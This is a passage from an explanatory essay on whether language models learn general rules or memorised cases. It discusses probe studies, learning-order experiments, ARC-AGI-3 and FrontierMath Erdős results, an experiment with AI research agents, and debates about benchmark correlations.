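The results support the idea that a model can learn a procedure such as discounting during pre-training, but they concern only one procedure applied to new numbers. Documents that influenced answers to one kind of mathematical question generally did not have a similar influence on other kinds, so the study is evidence about near transfer.

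### Information that a model doesn't use

A model could also hold information that never affects its answers. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the model's internal activity. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with ordinary prompts at finding parallels between stories that illustrate the same proverb, and between phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". They scored each method on how well it ranked the true parallels above other passages, where 1 is perfect.

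| | Stories | Phrases in sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small Llama model | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| The same model, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between phrases alone | – | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues infer that the Llama model holds information about the sermons that it can't use when prompted. The last row makes this much less convincing, because ranking phrases by distance worked better than the probe. Parallel phrases are usually close together, so the probe may mostly have detected position, which the prompts hid by listing the phrases in random order. The probe had also trained on labelled examples.

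The story task is much more like matching the fortress to the tumour, and on that task the probe did no better than prompting. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that models internally represent deep analogies that don't show up in their answers.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues tested for use with a medical question that described a pregnant patient's symptoms. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about a different symptom. The same method could show whether features for discounting become active when a model reads about the refrigerator loan, and whether strengthening them changes its advice.

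### A memoriser that seems to learn rules

Some claims about rules are based on the order in which a model learns distinctions. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a small GPT-2 model through pre-training. The model began to distinguish verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish "give" from "sell". They took this as evidence that the model learns general classes before individual words.

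Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, produced the same order with simulated learners that could only memorise. Each learner kept a separate record for each of 71 artificial verbs and never used one verb's record for another. After n observations of a verb, its estimate that word t comes next was

(count of t + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary, here 1,000. The number k controls how cautious the learner is. Suppose a word has followed a verb three times in ten. With k = 0.01, the estimate is about 0.15, but with k = 1, it is only 0.004.

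With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 98% or more of runs, but with k = 1, differences between the classes came first in 70% of runs. The order changed because Jian and Manning's measure for individual verbs requires the gap between verbs in the same class to reach a fixed size, which takes a cautious learner longer. Their measure for classes only requires the gaps between classes to be consistently larger than the gaps within them, however small both are.

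GPT-2 may still have learned the classes first, but the order of learning doesn't prove it. A delayed jump in test performance also need not mean that a rule has replaced memorised answers. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a grokking-like curve in a simple network that could not memorise its training examples at all.

The evidence from arithmetic is stronger. A learner that only memorised separate cases could not have solved the thousands of new sums that Nanda's network solved, and changing one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed a date as predicted. Ruis's results are in between, because a learner that compared each slope question with stored examples might also draw on the same documents every time. The shared influence therefore doesn't by itself prove that the models learned the formula.

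### Between a rule and a memorised case

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that class knowledge and word knowledge can be separated in a neural network. Part of learning how people use "give" is learning what it has in common with "sell". The same model can also both memorise and generalise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks memorised every wrong answer in their arithmetic training data, yet later became much better at new problems.

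Rules and memorised cases are better seen as two ends of a range, with partial procedures in between. Addition gives a rough way to measure this range, using the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

| What a model has learned | Pairs it helps with |
|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 1 |
| A 6 and a 9 in the last place give a 5 | 200 |
| Column addition with carrying | 10,000, and larger numbers too |

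Column addition is a general method that depends on memorised sums of single digits, so finding memorised facts inside a model doesn't show that it lacks a general method. How widely the model can combine those facts matters more than their presence.

The most convincing evidence that a network has learned a principle would be a single mechanism that it uses in many contexts and whose removal harms its performance in all of them. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 partly meets this standard, because the model uses it in sums, tables and citations, but it covers only one piece of addition. For conduct, Nadaf's persona directions come closer to the standard, although removing them after fine-tuning had only a partial effect.

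The removal test can give a false positive or a false negative. Damage to a model's general ability to read or calculate would harm every financial answer, so researchers also need questions that the removal should not affect. A model may also have several overlapping ways to do the same thing, as the model in Nikankin's study did, so removing one might do little harm even if the model has the principle.

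To test this with present value, researchers would look for activity that appears when a model discounts a loan correctly, then suppress that activity. If the model has a general principle of discounting, it should then also make mistakes about pensions, lottery prizes and the school roof, but still add up total repayments correctly. If only its answers about loans get worse, the researchers have found a procedure for loans.

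## What frontier systems do on new problems

Outside researchers can't run that test on the strongest models, because the companies that build them don't release the weights. Outsiders also don't know what those models were trained on, but they can set problems whose answers are very unlikely to be in the training data, such as unanswered mathematical questions or games with hidden rules.

### Games without instructions

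*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation that test how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills. The games come with no instructions. The player sees a grid and has to find out what the controls do, which object they move and what counts as winning. The games require no language or specialist knowledge.

According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), early levels introduce a game's mechanisms separately and later levels combine them. A player who has worked out the rules can therefore reuse them, while remembering the winning moves from one level helps little on the next.

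According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and people could solve all of them. ARC Prize set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among the players who finished it. Scores take account of how many actions a model needs, so a model that tries everything until something works does badly.

When the games came out in March 2026, the highest-scoring frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 0.50% under the foundation's revised April scoring (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

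Astra wrote itself short, code-like notes about where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. It relied on these notes in later turns, so they helped determine what it did, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and patrols, and compared the program's predictions with what happened.

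### One model, two scores

On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, Astra had to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

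| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws attention to the last row. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. So extra reasoning added little once the model could keep its earlier work. Astra could probably discover most of the rules in either harness, but lost track of them when it had to rely on its own notes.

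A critic could argue instead that the drop to 62.7% is itself a failure to transfer a skill to less familiar conditions, since OpenAI presumably trained Astra to work with these features. ARC Prize says a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

The 99.9% is also not comparable with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when Sol could keep its reasoning and compress its conversations, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. But tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so these settings probably don't explain all of Astra's result.

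Neither score shows how Astra became good at such games. Both scores come from games that ARC Prize has not published, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But other such games are public, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on those or on thousands of similar ones. If it did, the scores would reflect near transfer.

*DiG-bench* (2026) tests models on games both with and without giving them the rules, which separates discovering a rule from applying it. It also recreates the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, as closely as that format allows. A model that had only learned to handle grids would have trouble with the text versions.

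Astra's weights don't change during a game, so it learns about the rules in context. The result therefore can't test Smith's prediction about training a model on one loan after another. But it is evidence against the idea that models always need more experience than people to learn a new rule. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

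### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level. But these problems have known answers, so outsiders can't completely rule out that some of them were in the training data.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using unsolved problems. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues online. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all open in August 2026.

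Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access or human help. They had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

The success rate is low, but mathematicians had not settled any of the 68 problems either. Requiring proofs in Lean may also understate what the systems can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

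One of Astra's two results concerns the prime numbers that divide sums. For example, the numbers 1, 5 and 7 have pairwise sums of 6, 8 and 12, and the only primes that divide any of these sums are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that for a set of n numbers, the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster, and Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, though both bounds include a constant factor.

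Astra could not have memorised this proof, because no proof was known, but it could still have used methods it had seen many times. In the same way, no textbook lists the value of a loan that a bank invented this morning, but anyone who knows the present value formula can work it out.

Another of Astra's proofs uses an old technique to reach a new result. Additional attempts, often with larger budgets, produced this proof and brought the number of settled conjectures to five. The conjecture it settles is about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines called edges. It states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. With k = 4, for example, any graph with ten points and eleven edges must contain both a chain of four points and a point joined to three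 others.

The proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the points in some order, then choose a later point that shares an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this. Astra showed that if the graph does not contain a particular tree, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. Therefore

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree.

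Counting something in two ways is a standard technique in this field. The hard part was finding the right thing to count and proving the upper limit, which mathematicians had not managed since Erdős and Vera Sós proposed the conjecture in 1962. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged existing work.

Some AI solutions have used less obvious methods. Quanta Magazine describes one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. This is more like seeing that the fortress story applies to the tumour problem.

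Astra's success depended heavily on the problem. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved the result about primes in all four, but its 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. Those two results are therefore unlikely to be luck.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions, included solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The list accepts solutions by anyone, at any cost and with or without AI, so the 17 are not comparable with the two that Astra solved on a fixed budget.

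### Research without a checker

A model can use Lean to check whether its proof works, but most research has no such check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing power for experiments. For each paper, one of its human authors graded the agent's version on a six-point scale. One version received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

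The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Their judgment was much worse. One question was how to detect when a table of data differs systematically from a model's usual data. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

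The agents also reviewed their own drafts and never recommended acceptance, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts. In these reviews, the agents raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but they responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but did not test Astra.

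Developers can easily train models on engineering tasks, because a program can check the results. Decisions about which idea to pursue are much harder to score. The contrast in the agents' performance may mean that skills from checkable tasks don't transfer well to other work. But choosing a good research direction is also harder for people than running an experiment, so the same contrast could appear even if transfer were good.

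### Two competitive programmers

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is fundamental. In a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then create more.

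The comparison assumes much of its conclusion. A student who excels after 100 hours of practice was probably more talented from the start, so that student's better career would not prove that long practice makes a skill narrow. When Patel asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor.

Sutskever's stronger argument is that a 15-year-old has encountered a tiny fraction of the amount of data used to train a model, but already avoids some of the mistakes that models make. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly. It is less likely to explain why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, since these skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped, so he infers that people have a better general method of learning.

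But learning from less data is different from applying a lesson more widely. A model could need a million examples of loans to learn discounting and still apply it correctly to pensions and school roofs. The experiments on people also give reason for caution, since students often failed to apply a solution they had read minutes earlier.

Patel suggested that pre-training might give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice. If so, a model may not need to learn as efficiently as a person, because it has already practised almost everything.

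### Making most tasks familiar

Developers could take this further by adding more kinds of tasks to post-training. If they train a model on loans, pensions, leases and repairs, most financial questions from customers will resemble its training tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* quotes Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution".

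If this reply is right, models will be useful for most purposes even if they generalise poorly. But if practice on one task does little to improve performance on others, developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Sutskever says companies already have teams that produce new RL environments, often with popular tests in mind.

Test scores might show whether improvements are separate. Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that the best single weighted sum of benchmark scores captured about half of the variation between models. In another analysis, it compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks from different subjects as for those from the same subject.

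Epoch AI offers two explanations. One, which it calls the "deep" world, is that a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. The other, the "contingent" world, is that the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once.

Scores on different tests can rise together whether or not training in one skill improves another. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, each with more chess training and more loan training than the last. Both scores rise every time, so the rank correlation is 1, even if chess training doesn't improve performance on loans. Epoch AI acknowledges that release dates affect its correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

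It also found a weaker second pattern, "Claudiness": several Claude models were relatively good at tasks that involve acting in several steps, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on the first kind of task, so this is slight evidence for the contingent world. *ADELE technical blog* questions how much such analyses can show. Some other researchers have found one underlying ability and some have found three, which the blog attributes mainly to differences in the models they tested and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

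### A task that no developer has trained on

The different views make different predictions about a task that is unlike anything in a model's training.

| View | Prediction for the new task |
|---|---|
| Models generalise much worse than people | People given the same introduction do much better, and models need far more examples to catch up |
| Broad training makes most tasks familiar | Models do poorly until developers add similar tasks to the training, then improve quickly |
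| One general ability underlies most scores | The models that do best on other tests also do best on this one, without practising it |

The last prediction is compatible with the first, because models could share a general ability that is still weaker than a person's.

ARC-AGI-3 may have been close to such a task in March 2026. Models that did well on many other tests scored below 1%, while people could solve every game, as we would expect if Sutskever's claim were right. Six months later, Astra did well on both ARC-AGI-3 and advanced mathematics. That could be because its general ability had improved, or because OpenAI had trained it on similar games.

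Researchers could separate these explanations by inventing a new kind of task after several models have finished training and keeping it private. They would choose models released at about the same time, so that release dates could not create a correlation between results on the new task and on older tests. They would also give the task to people. If the models ranked the same as they did on older tests, that would support a general ability. If they ranked differently and improved only after practising similar tasks, that would support the argument from breadth.

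Epoch AI proposes a similar test but notes that nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for a model. Researchers could check this for an open model with published training data, although the result might not hold for a system like Astra.
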